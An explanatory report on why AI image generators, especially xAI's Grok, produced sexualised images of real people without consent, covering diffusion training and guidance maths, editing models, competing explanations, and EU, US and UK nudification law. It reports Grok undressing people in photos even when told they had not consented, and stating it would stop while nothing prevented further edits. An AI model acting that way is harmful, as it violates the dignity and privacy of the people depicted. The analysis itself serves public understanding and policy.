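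In a newer study, Chakraborty's team generated men and women in pairs from the same starting noise, changing only the word for the person's gender. In plain portraits, bare shoulders were about 60 percentage points more common among the women. When the request named an occupation, the model drew work clothes and the gap disappeared. Bare shoulders are not in themselves sexual, but the experiment shows that a single word can change how much clothing a model draws, and that the rest of the request can cancel the effect.

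In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters judged that 78% of a set of generated images of people contained no nudity or sexualisation. Neutral requests for women produced significantly less sexualised images than the other requests, while negatively worded requests produced more sexualised ones, whatever the person's gender. Models evidently don't sexualise women every time they draw them, and the wording of a request greatly affects how sexualised the image is, even when that wording has nothing to do with sex.

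### What training rewards

When a network learns by flow matching to remove noise from captioned pictures, the quantity that training reduces is:

error = average of (correct direction − v(noisy picture, time, caption))²

The correct direction leads from the noise back to the original picture, and v is the network's output. The average covers the training pictures and different amounts of noise. Every term in this formula concerns the picture and its caption, so none depends on who the person is, whether they agreed to appear, or how they would feel about the result.

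If a fifth of the training pictures with a certain caption show someone in revealing clothes, the network's error is lowest when it draws revealing clothes about a fifth of the time for that caption, even if everyone involved would prefer to see them less often. The basic objective rewards only low error, but developers can add later stages of training that reward other things, as OpenAI did when it trained its thinking model to turn rule-breaking requests into safe ones.

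Common measures of image quality can also miss sexualisation. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared generators using one score for how well a picture matched the request and two for how good it looked. These measures are standard and sensible, but a topless portrait of a singer at a festival could do well on all three.

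### How guidance strengthens an association

A network trained this way often follows requests too loosely. Most diffusion models correct for this with classifier-free guidance, which compares two predictions at each step of the drawing:

guided prediction = v(no request) + w × (v(request) − v(no request))

Here v(no request) is the network's prediction for a noisy picture when the text is empty, v(request) is its prediction for the same picture with the user's text, and w is the guidance scale. The term in brackets is the difference the request makes. When w is 0 the request has no effect, and when w is 1 the model uses v(request) unchanged. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference. Kim's team lists default values of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for FLUX.2, a newer open-weight model.

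To see why this can undress someone, consider which pictures guidance favours. Kim and colleagues write the target as:

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)^w

In this formula, x is a picture, y is the request, and p_w(x | y) is the probability of getting that picture from that request at guidance scale w. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p(x) is the picture's probability when there is no request, and p(y | x) measures how well the request describes the picture. Raising p(y | x) to the power w greatly magnifies small differences in fit.

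In an invented example, 10% of the people a model draws without any request wear revealing clothes, and a particular request raises this to 20% at w = 1. The request has raised the odds of revealing clothes from 1:9 to 1:4, multiplying them by 2.25. If the pictures within each group, revealing and non-revealing, all fit the request equally well, each further unit of w multiplies the odds by 2.25 again.

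| w | Odds of revealing clothes | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 4 | 2.85 | 74% |

At 7.5 the share would be 98%. An association found in one training picture in five would appear in nearly every generated picture, even though the request hadn't changed. Real generators don't follow the target distribution exactly, and real pictures don't divide into two uniform groups, so the percentages in practice will probably differ.

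Guidance can also make revealing clothes less likely. If a request already makes them less likely than they are with no request, as "a surgeon at work" presumably does, a larger w will reduce their likelihood further.

Kim's team tested how guidance affects the balance of men and women by asking FLUX.2 for people in various occupations at scales from 1 to 5. For occupations where most real workers are men, stronger guidance raised the share of men in 96.2% of cases, by an average of 18.2 percentage points in those cases. For occupations where most are women, it raised the share of women in only 39.6% of cases. The researchers traced this imbalance to the empty request, which on its own tended to produce women, so the difference in brackets pointed towards men. When they shifted that baseline towards men, the imbalance shrank. This is good evidence that the formula, and not only the training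 data, changes who appears. But the team did not measure clothing, so the formula's effect on sexualisation remains an inference from the mathematics.

In Chakraborty's experiment, about 80% of the final difference in layout between the man and the woman appeared in the first 10% to 20% of the generation steps. Expression and clothing took shape later. A model may therefore lay out a figure posing for the camera while the picture is still mostly noise, then add clothes that suit the pose.

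### Joining a face to a body it never belonged to

An image model can draw a particular person undressed even if its training data contains no such picture of them. It learns faces from some pictures and bodies from others, and can combine them because it uses the same network for both. This ability also makes generators useful, since they can draw scenes nobody has photographed, such as Napoleon on a skateboard.

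The mathematics of guidance helps to explain how a model can put a known face on an unclothed body. If a model averages its predictions for two requests, it moves towards pictures that are plausible under both. Chakraborty and colleagues used this for a benign purpose, to make men and women more likely to appear in the same working pose. They averaged the predictions for a man and a woman during the early steps, then continued with only the requested gender.

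Image models can generate a famous person's face from the name alone. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) compared generated faces with training pictures and found almost no resemblance for people who appeared in the data only a few times. The resemblance increased with the number of pictures, for both celebrities and politicians. Someone as widely photographed as Taylor Swift is among the people whose faces models reproduce most closely.

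Celebrities are nevertheless a poor test of whether a model combined faces and nudity it had learned from separate images, because the web already contains fake nudes of them. Birhane's team found doctored pictures of female celebrities in LAION-400M, so a model that used this dataset may have been trained on images that paired a star's name and face with somebody else's naked body. The model could produce a topless picture of Swift by combining separate images, imitating older fakes, or both.

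Image models can be adapted to depict private individuals. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes small add-ons that teach an existing model one person's likeness from as few as 20 photographs, without changing the model's original parameters. If the person is clothed in all of those photographs, any naked body the model generates must be based on pictures of other people. The body in such a fake isn't the victim's, though viewers have no easy way of telling.

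Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual fakes from a request board on the anonymous forum 4chan in early 2026 and estimated that 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had put that share at 4.7%. Part of the increase arose because the main site in the earlier work allowed only celebrities as targets. The automatic sorting was also only 88% accurate on a test set of 100 images. Still, thousands of these pictures evidently showed people whom no general-purpose model could have depicted from a name alone.

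Heikkilä's avatars fit the same explanation, since her selfies supplied her face and Stable Diffusion supplied the nudity. But she wrote that many of the pictures looked like generic Asian women and not like her, and she recognised herself more easily in the male versions. The 2022 model's associations with Asian women seem to have obscured her likeness as well as removed her clothes. Some of her avatars would therefore fail the test of showing a recognisable person. Newer systems reproduce a person's likeness much more reliably.

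### Why edited photographs are convincing

Editing models have become better at preserving a person's likeness because developers train them to do so. A typical training example consists of a photograph, an instruction and the picture that should result. If the instruction is to turn a blue jacket red, the correct result has a red jacket and the same face, hands and background. The model makes the smallest error when it carries out the instruction fully and leaves everything else unchanged.

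Customers want a retoucher to fill in the edited area realistically and preserve the rest of the picture, but the same two habits make a harmful edit convincing. Told to remove a colleague's clothes, a model with no other training would replace the clothed area with what it has learned about bodies and preserve the colleague's face, the office and the lighting. The colleague would remain recognisable because most of the picture would still be a real photograph of them.

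The 4chan study gives some idea of how well this works. A commercial detector of AI-generated pictures classed many images as real photographs. Cui's team ran those through a second detector, built to spot undressing, which flagged 2,363 of them, about 15% of all the sexual fakes among the still images. The researchers attribute the first detector's misses to the large authentic part of each picture. That explanation is plausible, though they built the second detector from only 206 examples, so it may have flagged some genuine photographs.

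Training on more examples of the same kind will make the model better at both ordinary retouching and harmful edits, unless some of the examples teach it which instructions to refuse.

### How far the explanation applies to closed models

Nearly all the evidence above comes from models that researchers could download. Wolfe's team did not test OpenAI's DALL·E because OpenAI had added safeguards of unknown design, which would have made the results impossible to interpret. Heikkilä noted that DALL·E and Google's Imagen were built in a similar way from similar kinds of data, but outsiders could not search that data as Birhane's team had searched LAION-400M. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm whether a company has removed most of the pornography or rewritten the captions.

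Even open models differ from one another. When Chakraborty's team ranked occupations by how differently each model depicted men and women, the rankings of any two models agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. All four models drew women posing more often and working less, but not in the same jobs. A figure measured on Stable Diffusion may therefore not hold for Grok Imagine or ChatGPT. Systems that generate pictures piece by piece may also depend less on guidance, or use it differently.

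It is hard to tell what caused Grok's festival video. Skewed data and strong guidance could have produced it, but so could a "spicy" preset that added words about nudity to the request, even in a model with no skew. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same request without any hidden wording from the preset, and then retrain the model on pictures that show women and men in similar clothes, and only xAI could do either.

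## Missing social upbringing, product decisions and users as explanations

One explanation for the errors is that image generators had no social upbringing, and nothing in their basic training objective depends on how the person in a picture would feel about it. Photo retouchers don't need a written rule against undressing people in photos, because they learned not to do it by growing up among others. This explanation has two main rivals. Clare McGlynn, the Durham University law professor who led the interview study of victims, blames the choices of the company behind Grok, while the company blames people who misuse its product.

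### What an upbringing supplies

When parents correct a child, many give a reason, usually that the child has hurt somebody. *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline*, by Julia Krevans and John Gibbs (1996), reported that children whose parents relied more on such reasons tended to be more empathic and more helpful. This is only a correlation, and empathic children may be easier to reason with.

Children also pick up norms that nobody teaches them. In *Young Children Attribute Normativity to Novel Actions without Pedagogy or Normative Language* (2011), Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello described an experiment in which three-year-olds only watched an adult handle an unfamiliar object as if this were its usual use. When a puppet later used the object differently, children protested.

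Concern for others starts even earlier. In *Sympathy through Affective Perspective Taking* (2009), Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello had toddlers watch one adult take or destroy another's belongings. The victim showed no emotion, yet these toddlers looked more concerned than those who had seen a harmless version, and they later helped the victim more. They could tell from the situation alone that someone had been wronged. A retoucher needs the same ability because the person in the photograph is not there to object.

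By the age of five, children also care who is watching. Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Tomasello found in 2012 that five-year-olds shared more and stole less in front of another child than when alone, while chimpanzees behaved the same either way. Children learn that the setting matters, too. In a 2009 experiment by Rakoczy and others, a game gave an object a different purpose at one spot, so using it in the ordinary way was a mistake there but fine at another spot. Three-year-olds objected only where it was a mistake, while two-year-olds did not make the distinction.

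These experiments involved toys and small possessions, so they don't directly show how an adult comes to refuse to make a sexualised edit, but they give a more exact list of what a machine might lack.

### Which parts an image generator lacks

Developers can correct an image generator by training it on examples of requests to refuse, as OpenAI does. But a child who is told why something was hurtful can apply the reason to new cases, whereas a model may learn little beyond the kinds of example its developers thought to include.

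The model rarely gets feedback from the people its images hurt. One of the women suing xAI posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January 2026 and found Grok's altered version the next day, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. She reported it to X, but a report does not by itself change the model, whereas most illustrators would remember such a complaint the next time a similar job came in.

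An audience makes no difference to the model either. Grok posted its edits in public under its own name, whereas people are usually most careful when they do that. Public disapproval can still affect the model through the company that runs it, which has a reputation to protect and introduced its restrictions after an international outcry.

Developers can tell a model about its setting through a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawsuit of November 2026 alleges that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. That instruction would make sense for a chatbot that kept refusing harmless questions, but in a service that edits strangers' photographs it removes a reason for caution that the model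 should get from its setting. Here the missing upbringing is hard to separate from a product decision, because someone at the company wrote the instruction.

### Three meanings of "lacking judgement"

A system may give the wrong answer when asked about the norm. It may answer correctly but fail to detect that the norm applies to a particular picture. Or it may detect that the norm applies and produce the picture anyway, because nothing connects that detection to the output.

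In 2021, ignorance of norms was still a serious problem for language models. That year, Liwei Jiang, Jena Hwang and colleagues described Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Human raters accepted 92.1% of its verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger model without this training. Users soon discovered that they could reverse some of Delphi's verdicts by adding that an awful act would make people happy. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected, in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, that predicting what crowd workers would say is not the same as making an ethical judgement.

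That objection still matters philosophically, but to refuse a picture, a product only needs to predict reliably that people would condemn it. Current language models can often do this. When Qwen3.5 searched Grok's conversations for sexualised images of real people, the human reviewer agreed with 58% of the cases it flagged. This is far from perfect, but it shows that a model anyone can download would have caught many of these requests.

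In January 2026, users publicly asked Grok to leave their photographs alone, and it replied that it would comply, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026). xAI said that Grok's replies were AI-generated and were not official statements. Such replies show that the chatbot could state the norm, but not that anything would stop it from editing the photographs later.

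The network that draws the picture, by contrast, contains nothing that corresponds to a rule about consent. Ignorance of the norm therefore fairly describes that network, but not a whole product that includes a capable language model.

The system's failure to recognise the case better explains some errors, such as the revealing festival stills or a picture sexualised through a series of small edits. It does not explain why Grok usually complied when Reuters reporters told it that the people in their photographs had not consented. Grok had that information, so either it gave the information too little weight or nothing made it act on it.

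Reuters counted 102 requests for Grok to put people in bikinis during a ten-minute period on 2 January. Dawn reports that Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in seven more, sometimes by stripping women to their underwear but going no further. Most of the requests disappeared within 90 minutes, so these figures are minimums and don't give a rate of compliance. The partial results suggest that Grok had a limit based on how much skin was showing rather than on whether the woman had agreed.

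Developers can train models to apply what they know to what they produce. *Deliberative Alignment*, a 2024 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes teaching chat models the text of the company's safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before answering. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 applies a related idea to pictures. OpenAI credits the mode's lower rate of rule-breaking images to training in how to redirect bad requests, so reasoning alone may not have been enough. Without that training, a planning model could plan the requested picture more skilfully.

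### McGlynn's case against xAI

When the festival video appeared in August 2025, BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* quoted McGlynn as saying, "This is not misogyny by accident, it is by design." McGlynn also said that platforms like X could have prevented such content but had made "a deliberate choice" not to. After the editing wave, McGlynn told Dazed that even a basic risk assessment would have identified the danger, and that Musk and X had deliberately chosen to have fewer guardrails than their competitors.

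The history supports the claim that xAI could have foreseen the abuse. In 2024, when Grok first offered image generation, it produced pictures of Swift, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in lingerie, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. The festival test followed a year later. Jess Weatherbed, the reporter who ran it, told BBC News that The Verge had picked Swift because it assumed she would be first on any list of protected celebrities. That same month, civil society organisations warned xAI in a joint letter that a flood of non-consensual deepfakes was one small step away. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, said xAI's image generation was already "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised", Dawn reports. Four months later, X put an edit button on every posted picture.

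There is also some evidence of a commercial motive. Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) cites Washington Post reporting that xAI was lenient towards explicit requests to make Grok more popular. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026), a group of state attorneys general noted that xAI had marketed Grok's permissiveness and concluded that Grok's ability to make non-consensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug".

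But "by design" can mean either that xAI wanted Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women without their consent, or that it wanted a permissive product, knew how some people would use it, and accepted that. The public evidence fits the second meaning much better. xAI banned pornographic depictions of real people in its policy and blocked some requests for them, which a company that wanted the pictures had little reason to do, except perhaps for appearances. McGlynn's argument holds under either meaning, because accepting foreseeable abuse to sell a product is also a choice.

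McGlynn also told BBC News that the unprompted nudity demonstrated "the misogynistic bias of much AI technology". Such a bias would affect xAI's competitors too. So even on McGlynn's account, xAI's choices explain why the bias reached users but don't fully explain where it came from.

### xAI's defence

In his warning of 3 January, Musk equated using Grok to make illegal content with uploading it, which puts the responsibility on users. The company has kept to this position. Rankin reports that in November 2026, under its new name of SpaceX Super Intelligence, it blamed "bad actors", said that it had promptly tightened its protections, and called for the prosecution of anyone who tries to make sexual images of minors or explicit images of real people without consent. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the company brought its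 first case against a user, a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

There is a decent argument for holding users responsible. The user chooses the photograph and the purpose, and is often the only party who knows whether the person pictured agreed. Adding a swimsuit to a photograph is harmless if the user is the person in it and is planning a holiday, but the picture would look the same if someone else had made it without consent. People also don't normally blame a camera's maker for what a voyeur does with it. The study of Grok's public replies gives the argument some support, because more than half of the confirmed cases came from a minority of users who kept asking.

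But the warning covers only illegal content, so in many places users who asked for pictures like the ones Reuters obtained had little to fear. The comparison with a camera is also flawed, because a camera doesn't compose the scene. Grok users could undress someone in a picture with one sentence, without the skill and time that ordinary editing software requires. Minnesota's law against nudification draws roughly this distinction by exempting tools that require real technical skill, according to The Next Web's *xAI says the First Amendment protects the right to build ‘nudify’ tools* (2026).

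xAI challenged that law in July 2026 with an argument about free expression. The law bans products that let users make realistic pictures showing intimate parts that an identifiable person had not exposed in the original photograph. xAI says it doesn't dispute the state's interest in preventing non-consensual nude images. Its complaint, as The Next Web describes it, is that the law also covers lawful expression, and might even reach pictures of shirtless men or people in swimsuits. Each violation can cost up to $500,000, so 100,000 banned images could cost $50 billion. xAI says it would have to strip back Grok Imagine's editing features to be safe.

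The worry about swimsuits looks overstated, as The Next Web also suggests, since the law concerns intimate parts. The point about penalties is stronger, because no filter is perfect. Grok's public account made more than 4.4 million images in nine days at its busiest. If only one in 100,000 had broken the law, the maximum penalty would have been $22 million. A company facing that risk would probably block many lawful pictures as well.

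Minnesota answered in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" behind such images. xAI told a federal appeals court that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, and the court then put the law on hold on 2 October while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The free-expression argument concerns what a state may require of a company and doesn't explain why Grok made the pictures.

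### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation implies a different pattern of errors. If the missing upbringing were the only cause, generators built in similar ways should make similar errors wherever people use them. If product decisions matter most, the errors should vary with settings, filters and companies. If users are mainly to blame, the errors should depend on what people ask for, and ordinary requests should be safe.

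The festival video counts against the explanation based on users, because Weatherbed asked for nothing more explicit than the "spicy" preset. It also counts against simple ignorance, because xAI had already blocked direct requests for nudity. In The Verge's tests, the same preset added only generic movement when a picture showed a child, so xAI could make the preset depend on who was in the picture, but it had not done so effectively for a named celebrity.

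An honest mistake remains possible, however. Gizmodo got similarly explicit results for other famous women, but some of its attempts produced blurred clips or a notice that the video had been moderated, according to BBC News. xAI evidently had a check on videos that sometimes worked. These results don't show whether the check was badly made or deliberately loose.

AI Forensics found that Grok could produce far more explicit pictures on its own website and app than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The settings and filters around the model may explain the difference, but xAI may also have used different models, and people may ask for more extreme things in private than in a public reply.

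The difference between countries is more telling, because a model's grasp of consent does not depend on where the user is. In January X blocked some pictures of real people in revealing clothes only where they were illegal, which Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology* describes as geoblocking. X was therefore able to block the pictures and chose where to do so.

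The sharp fall in revealing pictures on Grok's public account in January fits both rival explanations, since either new filters or the loss of non-paying users could have caused it. Neither required giving the model a sense of shame. The speed of the fall supports McGlynn's claim that X could have prevented much of the abuse. It is weaker evidence about motive, since a careless company can also fix a fault quickly once it tries. In *Elon Musk’s Grok must stop facilitating abuse*, published on 8 January, McGlynn (2026) asks why X had not acted sooner. Dawn reports that Musk had responded to some of the early bikini pictures with laughing emojis, so the delay wasn't due to ignorance of what Grok was producing.

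The best test is a comparison by Reuters, whose reporters made the same requests to Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. Grok mostly agreed, while the others refused. A missing social upbringing cannot explain why Grok behaved so much worse, because all four systems lack one, and neither can the users, because the same reporters tested them all. The most likely explanation is what the companies did after basic training, though they don't disclose enough about their training data to rule out differences there.

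Part of the difference may come from what xAI was trying to allow. According to Rankin, Virginia argues that most major developers prevented non-consensual images by stopping their products from making any sexualised images. Musk wants Grok to show partial nudity of imaginary adults. To allow that, xAI has to tell real people from invented ones, which is much harder than refusing all nudity. The aim is defensible and gives some support to the free-expression argument. But because xAI took on the harder problem, it needed better safeguards than its competitors, and it had worse ones.

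All three explanations can be true. Training gave the model its associations but no concern for the person pictured, xAI decided how to build the product around the model, and users supplied most of the abusive requests. How much each contributed depends on the error. Users are responsible when they ask Grok to undress a stranger, but much less so when an ordinary request produces a sexualised picture. Every generator needs safeguards because it lacks a social upbringing, and Grok did so much worse without them mostly because of xAI's product decisions.

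### Evidence that could settle the question

Nearly all the public evidence comes from outside xAI. Rankin points out that even the lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon draw heavily on news reports. Litigation could change this. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that a proposed class action in California accuses xAI of knowing the danger to women and girls and choosing to profit from it. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge has declined to pause the case or move it to Texas. xAI may therefore eventually have to hand over records.

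Internal test results from before each launch would be the most useful evidence. If testers had reported that ordinary requests with the "spicy" preset produced images of real people undressed, and managers had released the product anyway, McGlynn's account would be very hard to dispute. If nobody had run such tests, the failure would be better described as negligence than design. If the tests had shown almost no failures until users found ways around the safeguards, xAI's account would look much stronger, at least for those cases.

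Records of the launch decisions could show whether xAI removed working safeguards, as Virginia alleges, or never built them. They might also show whether anyone expected sexualised images to bring in users. Later documents are harder to interpret. The Minnesota Attorney General points out that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits, and treats this as a sign that the risks of Grok's permissive modes are well known. But the money also covers other claims, and because the reserve was set up after the scandal, it is weak evidence of what anyone knew before it.

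Training records would help show whether the data explanation is right. A lawsuit alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive pictures back into its training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If so, some of the model's bad associations come from xAI's own choices and not just from the web. If the records instead show careful filtering, the preset's hidden wording and the checks on finished clips become the more likely causes of the festival video.

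## What the law requires of those who make and run image generators

Lawmakers now put duties on the company that makes a generator, the business that runs one, the platform where a picture appears and the user who asked for it. Most of these laws cover only intimate images, and much of what Grok produced in January 2026 would therefore not have broken them.

| | Maker | Operator | Platform | User |
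|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | May not release a generator meant for intimate fakes, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards | May not use a generator for the purpose of making them | Must assess and reduce risks if very large, with no fixed removal deadline | Mainly national criminal law |
| United States (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | No duty | No duty | Must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | May not publish intimate fakes |
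| United Kingdom | May not make or supply a nudification tool | May not supply one | Must remove intimate images within 48 hours | In England and Wales, may not create, request or share intimate fakes |
| Canada | Needs consent to use personal information | Same | Same | Criminal Code, which Bill C-16 extends to fakes |

### What the EU ban covers

The newest and most detailed rule is the ban on intimate fakes that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, and it has applied since 2 December. The new Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes or alters such material. Much of the detail is in recital 12, part of the explanatory text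 at the front of the regulation. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but they don't create duties.

The ban covers a picture, video or sound recording only if it is realistic, depicts an identifiable person, and shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Realistic means that it presents the person's face, voice or body believably. The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's real one, but cartoons and physically impossible bodies don't count. Invented adults fall outside the ban because they aren't identifiable people. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

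Finally, the person must not have given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent to that particular use of AI. An actress who agreed to a nude scene in a film has therefore not agreed to a generated one.

A separate rule covers pictures that were already intimate. It allows brightening a nude photograph or changing its background, but not exposing more of the body or changing the sexual activity.

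The festival video of Taylor Swift would probably meet all four conditions today. A clip in which she only swayed suggestively would not meet the third condition.

### When a general-purpose generator breaks the ban

A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can break the ban in two ways. The simpler is to offer a system, such as a nudification site, whose intended purpose is to make intimate images of people without their consent.

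The second test applies to general-purpose generators and has two parts. First, the forbidden output must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, without significant technical modification. Second, the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent that output, allow for foreseeable misuse, and correct observed or reported misuse. A single strange picture that nobody can reproduce would not meet the first part. A company that knows about a weakness and does not fix it is in a much worse position.

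Grok's "spicy" preset shows how the test would work, although the ban did not exist when xAI released the preset. Under the European Union's text, "user-facing functionalities" such as presets are among the features that can make an output foreseeable. The result was also reproducible, since Gizmodo got similar videos of other famous women. Had the ban applied, xAI would have had to defend its safeguards. A block on typed requests for nudity would have been a poor defence, because an ordinary request combined with the company's own preset produced a topless video.

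Recital 12 names measures that could count as safeguards:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse
- safe design of prompts, and checks on them while the system is running
- controls on outputs, including classifiers and filters
- limits on use, and systems that detect abuse
- a way for people to report pictures and have the company act on them

These are examples, and the regulation doesn't require every provider to adopt all of them. Providers that keep control of their systems, for instance by offering them only through a website, may also have to track and report misuse. On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the ban applies, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

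### The dispute over "reasonable and adequate"

It is unclear from the regulation's wording how good a safeguard must be. The regulation sets no permitted failure rate and prescribes no test. Its article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while recital 12 accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider could meet the second standard without meeting the first.

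Suppose a generator makes 100 million pictures a week, one request in 10,000 seeks an intimate fake, and the safeguards stop 99% of those requests. The generator would still produce 100 intimate fakes a week. An engineer and a victim could reasonably disagree about whether that is a very good result or a failure, and the legal text doesn't settle the question.

Tying the standard to the state of the art helps when companies' safeguards differ, because a regulator could give several systems the same requests, as the Reuters reporters did, and ask why one complied when its rivals refused. It helps less when every company has the same weakness. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people, but that users can get around those blocks too.

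There are good reasons not to write a fixed list of safeguards into law. Image generators change quickly, and a required filter could be obsolete before a court heard the first case. A small company with a narrow editing tool also needs different checks from a company whose chatbot replies in public to strangers' photographs. Without a list, however, the law is vague about how much a provider must do, which matters most to a careful provider that wants to know when it has done enough. That vagueness would have been little help to xAI as a defence in January, when simple requests were enough to produce sexualised images of real people.

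A company may still offer a system for making intimate images of people who consent, but under recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* quotes the researcher Silvia Semenzin, who argues that whoever makes or shares the picture should have to prove consent. Otherwise the victim has to prove they did not consent, usually after the picture has spread.

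### Open-weight models

The second test is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because the developer loses control of them once people download them. The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its rules, but *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026) points out that the exemption doesn't cover prohibited systems. Someone who adapts a lawful open model for undressing people and offers the result as a finished product can therefore break the ban. It is less clear whether publishing only a model's parameters counts as supplying an AI system.

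AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions, warned during the negotiations against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver, the group argued that this would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few companies that already dominate it. The final text partly addresses the objection. Recital 12 makes the way a company releases its system a factor in judging which measures are reasonable, and anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the altered version.

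Who is responsible for a modified model will depend largely on what counts as "significant technical modification". Removing a safety filter from an open model can be a small change to the code, and so can plugging in an add-on that teaches it one person's face. If regulators consider such changes significant, responsibility passes to whoever made them; otherwise, the original developer may have to make the model itself resistant to them.

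### Businesses and private users

The AI Act calls anyone who uses a system under their own authority a deployer. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that asks for a beach scene and accidentally gets a nude picture of a real model has not broken it, even if the provider's safeguards were inadequate. The Verge's reporter, who asked for a singer at a festival, would be in a similar position. An agency that bypassed a filter to get the nude picture would have broken the ban.

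A business that builds an app on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is normally a provider, with the heavier duties. The maker of Lensa would be an example. It chose the prompts and put the product on sale, though it did not train the underlying model, Stable Diffusion.

Accounts of the ban differ on whether it covers private users. Alexandersson writes that it covers private individuals, and Stanciuc that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, and the 2026 regulation did not change that definition. The ban therefore probably does not cover a man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photograph, but it does cover the company that supplied the tool.

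National criminal law may still apply to a person who makes an intimate fake, particularly if he shares it. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise creating such a picture and then making it "accessible to the public", as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains. The directive does not require them to criminalise making a picture and keeping it.

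### Fines and enforcement in the EU

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €700 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification site that takes in €2 million a year could be fined at most €140,000, which may not deter a profitable one. Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

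The Commission and national authorities share supervision. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. The Commission also has a market regulator's powers over AI embedded in a very large online platform. Grok on X seems to qualify on both grounds, since SpaceX owns the model and the platform. National authorities supervise most other systems. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency has this role, and Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties.

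*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their efforts to comply seemed to consist mostly of asking users to tick a box confirming consent.

Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman who does not exist. None rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude version for free. The results are strong evidence that the sites don't check much, but they don't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects only real people. A site could in theory have recognised that the woman was artificial, though nothing suggests that any did. Mantzarlis proposes that regulators either gain full access to how the sites process photographs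 or allow tests with pictures donated by volunteers.

At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The obvious target for enforcement in such cases is the site's operator. Because a different company made the model, a national authority would normally handle the case.

The ban doesn't cover the platforms that lead people to these sites. The EU regulates them under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On the ban's first day, the European Commission used this law to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading.

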